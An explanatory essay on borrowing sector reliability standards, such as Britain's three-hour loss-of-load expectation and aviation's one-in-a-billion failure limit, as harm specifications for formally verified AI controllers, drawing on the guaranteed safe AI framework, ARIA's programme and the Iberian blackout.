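# Using existing sector reliability standards as harm specifications for verified AI

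## What is a harm specification, and why borrow one?

A harm specification is a formal statement of which effects of an AI system are acceptable, and how often the others may occur. The idea comes from research on verified AI, where it is usually called a "safety specification". Engineers in this field try to prove mathematically that an AI system will behave safely before it takes charge of something like a power grid or a medical device. Such a proof shows that the system keeps within its specification, but not that the specification is sensible, which depends heavily on who writes it and where they get their numbers.

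Regulated industries already have numerical safety and reliability criteria. Grid planners use a loss-of-load expectation, the expected number of hours or days a year when generation falls short of demand. Aircraft certifiers use a failure rate of one in a billion, and medical regulators use limits on how much less benefit a new treatment may provide than an old one. A tempting shortcut is to use one of these criteria unchanged as the AI system's harm specification, which makes it a borrowed standard.

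### A tank, a pump and a proof

A controller has to keep the water in a tank between 10 and 90 centimetres deep. Every minute, households draw off between 0 and 2 centimetres, and the controller either runs a pump that adds 2 centimetres or leaves it off. In the world model, which is the mathematical account of the system's surroundings, the next level equals the present level plus the amount pumped minus the amount drawn. The model gives a range for household use instead of predicting it. The specification is the requirement that the level never leave the band from 10 to 90 centimetres. The verifier is the procedure that produces or checks a proof that the controller meets the specification for every value in the range of household use.

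Suppose the controller pumps whenever the level is below 50, and the tank starts at 50. We can prove that the level always stays between 48 and 52. If it is in that range and below 50, the pump adds 2 and the households take at most 2, so the level ends the minute no lower than it began and at most 2 higher. If it is 50 or above, the pump stays off and the level drops by at most 2. Either way the level is still between 48 and 52 a minute later, and the same argument applies to every minute after that. Replacing the one-line rule with a neural network would make the checking much harder, but the logic would not change.

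The world model may include events that the controller can't prevent. Suppose the water main bursts about once in 200 years and drains the tank faster than the pump can fill it. Then no controller can meet the specification with certainty, and the verifier can only prove that the chance of leaving the band in a given year is at most about 1 in 200. The equations don't determine whether that risk is acceptable.

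The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the name guaranteed safe AI to the family of approaches that use a world model, a specification and a verifier to produce a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee may be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation grows. The world model has to cover every potential future effect that is relevant to the specification, and should err on the side of caution where feasible. The specification has to encode "societal risk criteria", which "should ideally be determined by collective deliberation".

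The paper's appendix states the definition in symbols, which show where a number is needed. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next (a set, for the same reason that the tank model has a range for household use). The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result lies "in some permissible set". For the tank, ψ could be the probability that the level leaves the band within a year, and the permissible set would run from zero up to some limit. The definition doesn't specify that limit, which the collective deliberation is supposed to supply.

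The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. In a simple case given by Dalrymple and colleagues, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy with a safety proof covering n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a tank controller that acts once a minute, a one-in-a-million chance of model error per step lowers the guaranteed probability of safety over a year to about 59%.

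### Why nobody simply writes down "do no harm"

The same paper ranks ways of obtaining a specification from Level 0 to Level 7, by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Level 0 has no specification. At Level 1 a pool of human judges relies on intuition, and at Level 2 a black-box AI interprets a specification written in ordinary language. Level 3 is a hand-written specification of limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. Level 4 has logic at the top but relies on neural components to connect human concepts to physical states. At Level 5 an AI assembles the specification from parts humans have audited. Level 6 is also hand-written, but it covers comprehensive properties that take substantial effort to formalise. A Level 7 specification would encode everything humans might want, in all contexts.

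The tank's band is a Level 3 specification, as is nearly anything one could borrow from a regulator. Level 3 is modest, but the scale measures what success would be worth without accounting for how likely it is, and specifications at the upper levels face the problem of defining harm.

Dalrymple and colleagues take the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. The specification could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. The word "harm" is also vague, and people disagree about whether someone in a borderline case has suffered it. A measurable proxy avoids the vagueness, but a proxy that tracks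 harm well in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the proxy, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

There are serious attempts at a general definition of harm, and the paper's appendix sketches one that draws on causal models. Every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the model includes a default utility, which is what one would normally expect in the situation. An event causes harm if the actual outcome is worse than the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a treatment leaves a patient at 0.6 where another would have left her at 0.9. The doctor's choice harmed her if the default is 0.8, but not if it is 0.5. The definition is precise, but the result depends on a default that somebody has to set by hand. The paper calls the definition an appealing starting point but says that applying it in a complex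 world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

Specifications are much easier to write for narrow tasks. Control engineers routinely write ones such as "the drone stays inside this region" or "the robot avoids collisions", because the task determines which few physical quantities matter. It can also help to specify the whole system rather than its parts. Engineers can state formally that a car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody has a satisfactory formal account of what it means to recognise one correctly. The paper suggests that a specification for automated medical research could limit how dangerous the molecules the system identifies are.

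### The case for borrowing

A narrow task settles what to measure but not how much of the bad outcome to allow. In a regulated sector, the regulator or planning body has already set that limit. The sector's engineers also have models of generation and demand, or of component failures, and a working method for calculating from them how much of the bad outcome to expect. An AI developer who borrows the standard gets a large part of the world model with it.

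Borrowing an existing standard also gives the limit more authority. If a software company decides that its grid controller may cause one blackout in fifty years, people will reasonably ask who gave it the right. A company that uses the limit already governing the grid can answer that a public body set that limit and has to defend it. This is not quite the collective deliberation that the 2024 definition requires, but it is much closer than a number chosen by the developer's own engineers.

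This matters more as proofs become easier to produce. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann sets out the current thesis, dated May 2026, of a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. Ammann observes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people then have to audit carefully. A standard that engineers and lawyers have already argued over has had at least some of that auditing.

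A limit also has a technical advantage over an instruction to make things as safe as possible. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely, so that it has no reason to optimise endlessly. A system given a limit of 1 in 10,000 can stop optimising once it meets that limit.

### How much of this anyone has proposed

The 2024 paper observes that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass exceptionally rigorous certification, and argues that AI systems which are as safety-critical should face standards "at least as strict". It adds that developers in other safety-critical industries have to state every assumption behind the conclusion that a system meets the required risk thresholds, so that the regulator and the public can challenge those assumptions, and it calls for the same kind of oversight for AI. It does not suggest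 taking the threshold itself from one of those industries.

ARIA's own documents come a little closer. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research on social questions, has a footnote on societal risk curves, which plot how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. To use invented figures, such a curve might tolerate an accident with ten deaths once in a thousand years, and one with a thousand deaths only once in a million. According to the footnote, nuclear energy and aviation commonly use these curves to decide what risk is acceptable, and ARIA is interested in "extending and adapting their use for high-stakes AI". ARIA would be borrowing the format more than any particular figure. An earlier call for teams to work on applications, also ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), asked the teams to produce models and specifications by drafting them by hand "or identifying existing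 ones", but gave no further detail.

The nearest thing to a worked case is a magazine article, *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025). David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author, was running the ARIA programme when a blackout hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025. His article proposes AI controllers for power grids. Domain experts, with help from AI, would turn a grid's safety requirements into equations, such as that the voltage must stay above some level X or that the backup supply must always be good for another Y minutes. The AI would produce a proof that its actions keep those quantities within bounds, a separate program would check the proof, and after deployment the operators would keep monitoring whether the real grid still matched the model. Dalrymple also expected savings, arguing that grid operators keep spare fossil-fuel plants running and waste renewable power because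 they don't know precisely how close they are to a blackout. A controller that measured those margins precisely could run the grid closer to its limits, so it matters where the limits are set.

The article doesn't give values for X and Y. A borrowed standard would supply them, or replace them with a limit on how often the power may go out. Dalrymple comes close to borrowing a standard when he holds up nuclear power as a model. He writes that nuclear standards often require systems to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dangerous failure per year, but he cites no regulation for the figure and doesn't propose applying it to grids.

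The full proposal is to take the sector's own reliability figure, write it into the specification as the permissible limit, and prove that the AI system stays within it. No single work appears to set this out under one name. It is reconstructed here from parts found in these documents, and their authors might not all agree with it.

### The five parts of a standard

Dalrymple's nuclear figure can't yet serve as a specification, even though it looks complete, because it doesn't define "dangerous failure" or "system". A dangerous failure could be damage to the reactor core, a release of radiation, or a safety device that doesn't work when the operators need it. A system could be the whole plant or one part of it. If a plant contains fifty systems, each allowed one dangerous failure in 10,000 years, and any such failure is enough for an accident, the plant can expect an accident about once in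 200 years, compared with once in 10,000 years if the figure covers the whole plant.

Using a standard as a harm specification requires knowing five things: the harm it counts, the exposure unit (what the rate is counted over, such as a flight hour, a year or a patient), the limit, the apportionment (how the whole system's permitted risk is divided among its parts), and the evidence of compliance that the responsible body accepts. The table gives these for the tank, with an invented limit, and for the nuclear figure.

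| Part | The water tank | The nuclear figure in Dalrymple's article |
|---|---|---|
| Harm counted | Level outside 10–90 cm | "Dangerous failure", undefined |
| Exposure unit | One tank for one year | One year of an unspecified system |
| Limit | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Apportionment | Half to the water main, half to the pump, sensor and controller together | None given |
| Evidence accepted | A checked proof for the controller, maintenance records for the rest | Quantitative risk assessment, with verification and validation |

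A sector's overall reliability figure rarely applies directly to the component that an AI system replaces, because the permitted failures have to be divided among all the possible causes. A borrower is most likely to overlook this apportionment. The tank as a whole is allowed to fail once in a hundred years, but the burst main accounts for half of that allowance, and the controller shares the rest with the pump and the sensor. The controller's own specification must therefore be much stricter than one failure in a hundred years.

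A borrowed standard may count harm that the AI did not cause. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the ARIA programme's original thesis, gives an example of a specification that counts only the harm an AI adds: an upper bound on the probability that an AI controller harms someone who would have been fine had the AI done nothing. Loss-of-load expectation, by contrast, counts every hour of shortfall, whatever the cause. Suppose an AI controller is added to a grid with an expected shortfall of eight hours a year, against a limit of four, and cuts it to five. The controller fails the borrowed standard, although it may well pass Dalrymple's test. On a grid with an expected shortfall of only one hour, a controller that raised it to three would meet the standard and plainly do harm. Anyone who borrows a sector's standard therefore has to decide whether the proof should limit total harm or only the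 harm the AI adds.

### ARIA's turn to cybersecurity

For a while, ARIA seemed likely to test something like this. Dalrymple's thesis, first published in February 2024, named electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile telephone networks as possible early demonstrations. He listed seven criteria for a good application area, including that scientists already understand the system in principle, that unreliability is what keeps AI out of it, and that an existing controller provides a baseline for comparison. None of the seven concerns whether the sector has an agreed limit on risk, which is further evidence that borrowing was never the plan. Still, some of the areas he picked had well-established standards. In August 2024 ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten teams to work on physical applications like these. It set verified software aside, saying that the AI community already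 regarded it as possible and valuable.

Two years later the priorities had reversed. ARIA first dropped the part of the programme meant to develop specialised machine learning. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills without ARIA's help. By then his leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections on which power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend. He wanted results sooner, and feedback comes faster in information technology than in physical infrastructure.

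Ammann, who now directs the programme, made the change official in the thesis of May 2026: "Our initial focus is cybersecurity." She reports that £18 million once meant for machine learning has gone to tools for modelling and proof. The work is urgent, she says, because AI is getting better at attacking computer systems. She also gives a political reason for the change. The original plan was made in the hope of an international consensus that powerful AI should run only behind verified safeguards, and she thinks such a consensus has become less likely. ARIA put the new focus into practice in May with a call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), and has £20 million for the work. The teams are to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will attack what they build.

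This is an accidental setback for borrowed standards. A firewall specification lists properties that hold against an attacker with certain powers. It contains no annual rate, and cybersecurity has no accepted failure rate to put there. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices for when the tools mature, and she leaves open whether ARIA will invite another round of applications in 2027. The programme is due to end that December.

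## What does an electricity reliability standard require?

Electricity, unlike cybersecurity, has an accepted yearly limit on failure. Britain's limit is a loss-of-load expectation of 3 hours a year, and planners in much of North America aim for one day in ten years. A developer could use either figure directly in a specification, but would still need to check what it counts. The calculation has no term for the software that runs the grid.

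### Counting the hours

Nobody knows which power stations will break down next January or how cold it will be, but planners can estimate the probabilities. For each hour t of the year, let Cₜ be the capacity available and Dₜ the demand. The loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) adds up, over all 8,760 hours, the probability that capacity is below demand:

LOLE = Σₜ P(Cₜ < Dₜ)

A hundred hours with a 1% chance of shortage therefore contribute one hour. LOLE takes no account of how large the shortage is. Expected unserved energy (EUE) does, because it adds up the average size of the gap:

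EUE = Σₜ E[max(Dₜ − Cₜ, 0)]

A hypothetical island has three 100 MW generators, each out of service 5% of the time, independently of the others. Demand is 250 MW for 20 hours a year and 100 MW for the other 8,740. In a peak hour the island needs all three generators, and the chance that at least one is out is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%. In an ordinary hour one generator is enough, so a shortage occurs only if all three are out, which has a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000.

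| Demand | Generators working | Probability | Gap | Hours of LOLE | MWh of EUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 MW, 20 hours | 2 | 13.54% | 50 MW | 2.71 | 135.4 |
| 250 MW, 20 hours | 1 | 0.71% | 150 MW | 0.14 | 21.4 |
| 250 MW, 20 hours | 0 | 0.0125% | 250 MW | under 0.01 | 0.6 |
| 100 MW, 8,740 hours | 0 | 0.0125% | 100 MW | 1.09 | 109.3 |
| Whole year | | | | about 3.9 | about 267 |

The island's LOLE is slightly above a 3-hour limit. Most of it comes from peak hours with one generator out, but ordinary hours with no generation, though rare, account for 41% of the missing energy.

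The result depends heavily on the assumption that the generators fail independently. If they share a gas pipeline, and a fault in it stops all three for 0.1% of the year, LOLE more than triples, to 12.7 hours, although each generator is hardly less reliable than before.

Three hours of LOLE should usually mean less than three hours of blackout. The UK Government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013), which derives the British limit, explains that before the grid operator disconnects anyone, it can lower the voltage slightly, order generators up to their maximum output, and call for emergency supplies through the cables to neighbouring countries. These measures should resolve most shortfalls with little effect on customers. EUE likewise overstates the energy customers would lose, since much of what it counts as missing would still reach them.

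Countries also differ on when a shortfall begins. Four independent experts, who check the calculations of Britain's grid operator, NESO, for the government each year, discuss this difference in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026). British law counts a shortfall from the moment the operator has to begin emergency measures, whereas the European Union's energy regulators count only from the moment customers lose power. Three hours under the European definition therefore correspond to a much higher figure under the British one, and the panel complains that it's often unclear which definition a neighbouring country is using.

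Britain preferred LOLE to EUE partly because it made comparison with other countries easier. In 2013 the UK Government noted that Ireland had a limit of 8 hours, the Netherlands 4 and France 3. But it was not sure that these countries measured the same thing, so the comparison may not be reliable.

### One day in ten years

The American rule is older. In 1947 Giuseppe Calabrese published a method for calculating the expected number of days a year on which peak demand would exceed available capacity. Planners gradually settled on one such day in ten years as acceptable, and this was the norm by the 1960s.

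People read the one-day-in-ten-years rule in two ways. On Calabrese's method, it means 0.1 days a year, and any day with a shortfall counts in full, even if the shortfall lasts ten minutes. Others convert the day into 24 hours spread over the decade, or 2.4 hours a year. If a typical shortfall lasts three hours, the first reading allows one shortfall in ten years and the second allows eight.

Texas recently wrote its own version into law in the Texas Administrative Code, which sets a limit of one loss-of-load event in ten years on average. The code labels this "0.1 loss of load expectation", but it counts events rather than days, so a shortage that runs past midnight counts once. The longest shortage should last less than 12 hours, with a 1% allowance for exceeding that. The deepest must be small enough for the operator to manage with rolling outages, in which districts take turns going without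 power. ERCOT (2024), which runs most of the Texas grid, explains that several criteria help policymakers deal with extreme events as well as frequent ones.

ERCOT must test its grid against these limits every three years, beginning in 2026, according to the American Public Power Association. In March 2026 the inputs were still under discussion. ERCOT (2026) summarised comments from 15 parties, nearly all of whom wanted it to update its estimate of the cost of new generating capacity before the first assessment.

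Critics of the one-in-ten rule object that nobody derived it from costs. Engineers found that it produced a grid few people complained about, and later planners kept it. Judging whether such a grid is worth the money takes a separate calculation, which Britain has done.

### How Britain calculated its three hours

Consider one extra kilowatt of generating capacity, built purely as insurance. It makes a difference only in hours of shortage, and in each of those it supplies one kilowatt-hour that customers would otherwise have gone without. Over a year it therefore saves as many kilowatt-hours as there are hours of LOLE. Customers value each of them at the value of lost load (VoLL), the estimated worth to them of a unit of electricity they do not receive. Adding capacity pays for itself until the saving equals the yearly cost of the extra kilowatt, which the industry calls the cost of new entry,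 or CONE:

CONE = VoLL × LOLE, so LOLE = CONE ÷ VoLL

The UK Government based CONE on the cheapest kind of new plant, a simple gas turbine. Assuming a working life of 25 years and a 7.5% return for the investor, it calculated a CONE of £47.18 per kilowatt per year. It used a VoLL of £16,950 per megawatt-hour, or £16.95 per kilowatt-hour. Dividing CONE by VoLL gives 2.78 hours per year, which the Government rounded to a standard of 3 hours.

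The VoLL came from a survey by London Economics, a consultancy, which asked households and small businesses to choose between hypothetical power cuts and payments. People demanded more money to accept a cut than they would pay to avoid the same cut. The officials used the higher set of answers, reasoning that people feel they already own a reliable supply. They left out large industrial users on the assumption that these could respond to high prices or sell their flexibility. They then took a weighted average for a winter weekday at peak time. Whether answers of this kind are a fair basis for a public limit is open to argument, but they plainly have a large effect on it:

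| Whose losses set the VoLL | VoLL per kWh | Limit if capacity is cheap (£31.89 per kW) | Central cost (£47.18) | Expensive (£66.21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Households only | £10.29 | 3.10 hours | 4.59 hours | 6.43 hours |
| Weighted average | £16.95 | 1.88 hours | 2.78 hours | 3.91 hours |
| Small businesses only | £35.49 | 0.90 hours | 1.33 hours | 1.87 hours |

The UK Government's figures varied between documents. Its *Capacity Market Impact Assessment* (2013) used £17,000 per megawatt-hour in its main case and £30,000 in its most favourable one. At the central cost of capacity, the higher figure would have given a limit of about 1.6 hours.

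The calculation also contains a mismatch. According to the expert panel's 2026 report for the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, British LOLE begins with the first emergency measure, but the VoLL appears to be the cost of an actual disconnection. An hour of slightly lower voltage costs customers much less than an hour without power. If most hours of LOLE are milder, the average hour costs less than £16.95 per kilowatt, and the same formula would give a standard of more than three hours.

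An American planner can also use the formula to check the one-in-ten rule. With the British cost of capacity as an illustration, a limit of 2.4 hours a year makes sense if customers value a lost kilowatt-hour at about £20, which is close to the London Economics figure. If the rule instead means one three-hour shortage in ten years, the limit is 0.3 hours a year and the implied value rises to £157. The critics' complaint is therefore much stronger against the stricter reading than against the looser one.

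The British figure is an optimum rather than an ordinary safety limit. On a grid with an LOLE of half an hour, the additional spare capacity would cost more than customers think the extra reliability is worth, and on this reasoning an AI system that used up the spare margin would benefit them. A harm specification instead treats the same number as a ceiling, so any lower value is acceptable.

### The limit Britain works to

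The panel's report also shows that the capacity NESO recommends for Britain would give an LOLE below 3 hours if the central forecast is right. NESO's method is cautious. It compares possible amounts of capacity across a range of scenarios and recommends the amount whose worst mistake would cost the least, pricing shortages at the VoLL and surplus capacity at CONE. In 2025 and 2026 NESO added a further margin to match the caution of earlier years. For the winter of 2027/28, the margin is 0.4 GW out of a recommended purchase of 5 GW.

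NESO must have "regard to" the standard, and the minister must take it into account, but the law does not require either to hit it exactly. The panel notes that a blackout would damage NESO's reputation, while surplus capacity costs it nothing. One would therefore expect NESO to tend to buy too much, although the panel has no evidence that it has done so to any serious degree.

The panel has no authority to recommend a different limit, but in 2025 and again in 2026 it urged the government to revisit the standard and to update the VoLL and CONE, which are both more than ten years old. The UK Government's *Exploring reliability standard metrics in net zero transition*, a study by the consultancies LCP Delta and Frontier Economics, had already questioned whether the metric itself captures the risks of a grid that runs mainly on wind and sun. The government has so far kept the 3-hour standard,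 which ministers confirmed in a letter to NESO on 14 July 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Capacity Market reset*. They also decided to buy the full 5 GW, including the extra margin.

A developer who copied the official figure would therefore give an AI system a looser limit than the one Britain's planners have followed since 2014. To use the planners' limit instead, the developer would have to calculate the LOLE that each year's purchases imply, which depends on NESO's model and on how cautious the minister is that year.

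### Writing LOLE as a specification

The specification ψ must give a value between 0 and 1 for a policy π in a world model m, so LOLE has to be divided by the 8,760 hours in a year:

ψ(π, m) = E[number of hours in the year with Sₜ < Dₜ] ÷ 8,760

Here Sₜ is the power the grid can deliver in hour t when π is in control. The permissible set runs from 0 to 3 ÷ 8,760, or about 0.00034. Because the limit applies to an expectation, a single year may have twenty hours of shortage if enough other years have none.

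A verifier would apply the limit more strictly than planners do, because its guarantee has to hold for every probability in the world model's range. Suppose the island's engineers know only that each generator is out of service between 4% and 6% of the time. At 4% the LOLE is 2.9 hours and the island passes, but at 6% it's 5.3 hours. A planner might reasonably use the middle value, but a verifier would have to use 6%, so the island would need more capacity to satisfy the same standard.

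Weather creates a similar difficulty on a real grid. The panel thinks the greatest risk of a long shortage in Britain comes from several dark, windless spells in one winter, and warns that the model's 34 years of weather records may be too few to represent the worst of them. A world model used in a proof would have to include winters that nobody has recorded.

Planners compare demand with Cₜ, the available capacity, and assume that someone will use it properly. The specification replaces Cₜ with Sₜ, which also depends on what the controller does. This matters most for batteries, because the energy they have available at six in the evening depends on decisions made at noon.

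Suppose the island buys a 50 MW battery that can last through any peak, and puts an AI controller in charge of charging it. When the battery is full, it covers the gap left by one missing generator, and the island's LOLE falls from 3.9 hours to about 1.2. If the controller has left it empty, the gap remains. Each peak hour has a 13.5% chance of exactly one missing generator, and there are 20 such hours, so the controller can cost the island at most 2.7 hours:

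LOLE ≈ 1.24 + 2.71 × (share of peak hours with an empty battery)

With the 3-hour standard as its only specification, the controller could leave the battery empty in 65% of peak hours and still pass. The verifier would have proved that the island is reliable enough, which is true, and almost nothing about whether the controller does its job. If the planners instead allot the controller 0.1 hours of the total, an empty battery is acceptable in at most 3.7% of peak hours. (The example assumes that empty batteries and broken generators coincide only by chance. In reality a battery is most likely to be empty when a generator has already been out for some time, so the limit would have to be tighter still.)

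The British standard does not specify how large the controller's share should be. Planners do share out reliability among power sources, by discounting each source according to how much they can count on it when supplies are tight. For 2030/31, the panel recommends counting a cable to France at 71% of its full capacity and one to Norway at 75%. This method gives no separate allowance to whoever decides when to use the sources, so a developer would have to agree one with the planners.

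### The Iberian blackout

Countries use LOLE to plan how many power stations to build or keep. A grid with plenty of capacity can still collapse within seconds, so operators follow a different set of rules to run it from moment to moment. Frequency must stay close to its set value, 50 cycles per second in Europe, and it falls when generation drops below demand. Voltage must stay within a set range at every point on the network. Under the N-1 rule, the grid must also stay within these limits after losing any single component, such as a line or a large generator.

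The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, which Dalrymple used to argue for verified grid controllers, shows how separate the two kinds of rule are. It was the worst on the European grid in over twenty years, but capacity wasn't short, so a planner calculating Spain's LOLE for that day would have counted no shortfall. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), a trade summary of the official factual report, notes that the day's assessments had found enough generation to meet expected demand and no breach of N-1. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintains that the power stations running that day were sufficient. It has an interest in the matter because it ran the network, but the official investigation also puts the cause elsewhere.

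The cause was excessive voltage. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which passes back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields around lines and equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and push the voltage up. Generators and devices called shunt reactors can absorb reactive power and bring the voltage down.

The official account is the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, whose 49-member panel also included regulators. Late that morning, operators noticed power swinging back and forth across the network. They damped the swings with an agreed procedure that also reduced the load on the lines, and the voltage rose but stayed within its permitted range. Just before 12:33, a transformer in Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. Nineteen seconds later 727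 MW disconnected in Badajoz, and a second after that another 928 MW disconnected in five provinces. Each loss removed generators that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and protection systems disconnected more generators. Within another four seconds the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

The grid's automatic defences then disconnected customers, as they were designed to do when frequency falls. This restores the balance between supply and demand when generation is short, but it doesn't lower an excessive voltage and may even raise it by reducing the load on the lines. The grid collapsed even though the defences worked as designed. Spain didn't have its whole transmission network back until four the next morning.

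The panel found no single root cause. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel's public summary, lists several interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and differences in national practice. Some of these are relevant to writing specifications. Spain's wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so when they reduced output they also did less to hold the voltage down. Conventional power stations had to meet a reactive power target at least 75% of the time, but the rule didn't specify how fast they should respond to a sudden change, and there was no penalty for missing the target. A station could comply and still be off target at the critical moment. Staff controlled the shunt reactors manually. About 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32, and staff could not connect the rest in time.

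That last detail supports Dalrymple's case, since software could have switched the remaining reactors much faster than people did. The harder part is deciding what to prove about the software. Operating limits translate easily into a specification, because they have the same form as the band for the water tank: at every point i of the network and every moment t,

V_min ≤ Vᵢ(t) ≤ V_max

There is no yearly allowance to divide up, but somebody still has to supply the two numbers, and the sector's own numbers could have failed in the Iberian outage. Portugal's upper limit on its 400 kV network was 420 kV, while Spain allowed up to 435 kV on occasion. Meyer-Tien, in *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, points out that Spanish generators were entitled to disconnect at 435 or 440 kV. A controller proven never to exceed the Spanish limit could therefore have held the network at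 the voltage where generators start to disconnect. The Iberian grid would also have satisfied Dalrymple's minimum voltage until the collapse was under way, because the voltage was too high.

N-1 also has a gap, because it covers the loss of only one component. Digital Substation, another trade publication, reports that by the operators' own calculations the system had been N-1 secure all morning, but dozens of plants disconnected that day for a shared reason. Extending the rule to every pair of failures takes far more computation, since a network with 5,000 components has 5,000 single failures and about 12.5 million pairs, and it would still have missed a cascade of this size. A specification could instead require that no permitted state of the network can set off a chain of disconnections. That would come closer to what people want from a grid, but it needs a world model that includes every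 generator's protection settings. The panel found that many of those settings did not match the rules or the needs of the system.

One way to narrow the gap is to consider voltage at the planning stage. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, which looks at the lessons for Britain, recommends modelling voltages and possible failures properly in investment planning as well as in daily operation. If planners did this, a British reliability standard might eventually cover some of what went wrong in Spain, whereas the present one covers none of it.

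### What an ARIA grid project chose

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes SAGEflex, a University of Oxford project in the ARIA programme that has worked on this kind of controller. Britain expects to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries over the next decade, and together they could adjust their consumption by as much as several large power stations produce. A central computer can't feasibly control each device, so the researchers use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to train many AI agents to coordinate them. Grid companies won't adopt the method at present because it has no safety guarantee.

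The team planned to build a series of test problems and a software platform for training and comparing controllers. It would then connect the platform to ARIA's "gatekeeper", the verified component that would check an AI system's actions before they take effect. Its third objective was to collect requirements from the application to guide the gatekeeper's design. The team therefore intended to work out the specification during the project and did not start from an existing reliability standard.

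PSAL Oxford's results so far concern grid operation. One is a method for training large groups of devices that accounts for local network limits and uncertainty. Another has data centres reduce the power drawn by their AI chips within moments of a fall in frequency, to help the grid recover. PSAL Oxford mentions neither LOLE nor any other yearly failure rate. The omission is sensible for this kind of controller, because its mistakes would first show up as an overloaded cable or a voltage outside its band, long before they changed estimates of how many power stations the country needs.

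Existing operating rules would still need some adjustment. N-1 treats a power station as one component and requires the grid to survive its loss. A million car chargers look like a million tiny components, and losing any one of them is trivial. But if they all run the same software, a single fault could switch them off together. That would disturb the grid as much as losing several large power stations at once, which is more than N-1 requires it to withstand unless the rule counts the software as a component.

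## What does aviation's one-in-a-billion failure rate require?

Aircraft certifiers would treat that shared software fault as a single failure, however many chargers it switched off. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft manufacturers, defines a single failure to include any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. The limit of one in a billion per flight hour is an additional requirement, and it applies separately to each way in which an aircraft's systems could fail catastrophically. Certifiers don't apply this limit to software, so an AI developer who adopts it is using it in a new way.

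### How severity sets the limit

Both requirements come from rule 25.1309, which covers airliner systems and equipment. Its safety criteria date from 1970. The FAA revised them in its final rule *System Safety Assessments* (August 2024), partly to match European requirements more closely. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes a nearly identical rule among the equipment requirements that begin with *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*.

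A manufacturer starts by listing failure conditions, which are states that result from one or more failures or errors and affect the aircraft or the people in or near it. It then grades each condition by its effects, and the grade determines how often the condition is allowed to occur.

| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted frequency, in words | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | Probable | About 10⁻³ |
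| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | Extremely remote | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 10⁻⁹ |

The limit applies per flight hour, averaged over the life of every aircraft of the type. In practice the manufacturer calculates the probability of the failure condition on a typical flight and divides it by the flight's length in hours. This would understate the risk from equipment that matters only briefly. Suppose an automatic landing system has a 4-in-a-billion chance of causing a crash at each landing, on an aircraft whose average flight lasts eight hours. Dividing by eight would put it at half the limit. The FAA therefore has manufacturers count such risks per flight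 and divide by one hour, so the system stays at 4 in a billion. If the aircraft is meant to land in fog, the calculation should usually treat fog as certain, so the manufacturer can't offset poor performance in fog with good performance on clear days.

The landing system fails, though not by much, because the FAA may accept up to three times the limit as being "on the order of" one in a billion. The FAA allows this because data on component failures are rarely precise. A verifier needs an exact limit, so anyone borrowing the standard would have to choose a number between one and three in a billion.

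A failure condition is officially "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of the type. For a large fleet, this is stricter than the limit of one in a billion per flight hour. If a manufacturer sells 5,000 aircraft and each flies for 60,000 hours, the fleet flies 300 million hours, and a failure condition exactly at the limit has about a 26% chance of occurring at least once. With a hundred such conditions, the expected number of catastrophes is thirty. The FAA therefore doesn't accept the numerical limit alone, and can reject a design that meets it if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The FAA also says that its figures are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

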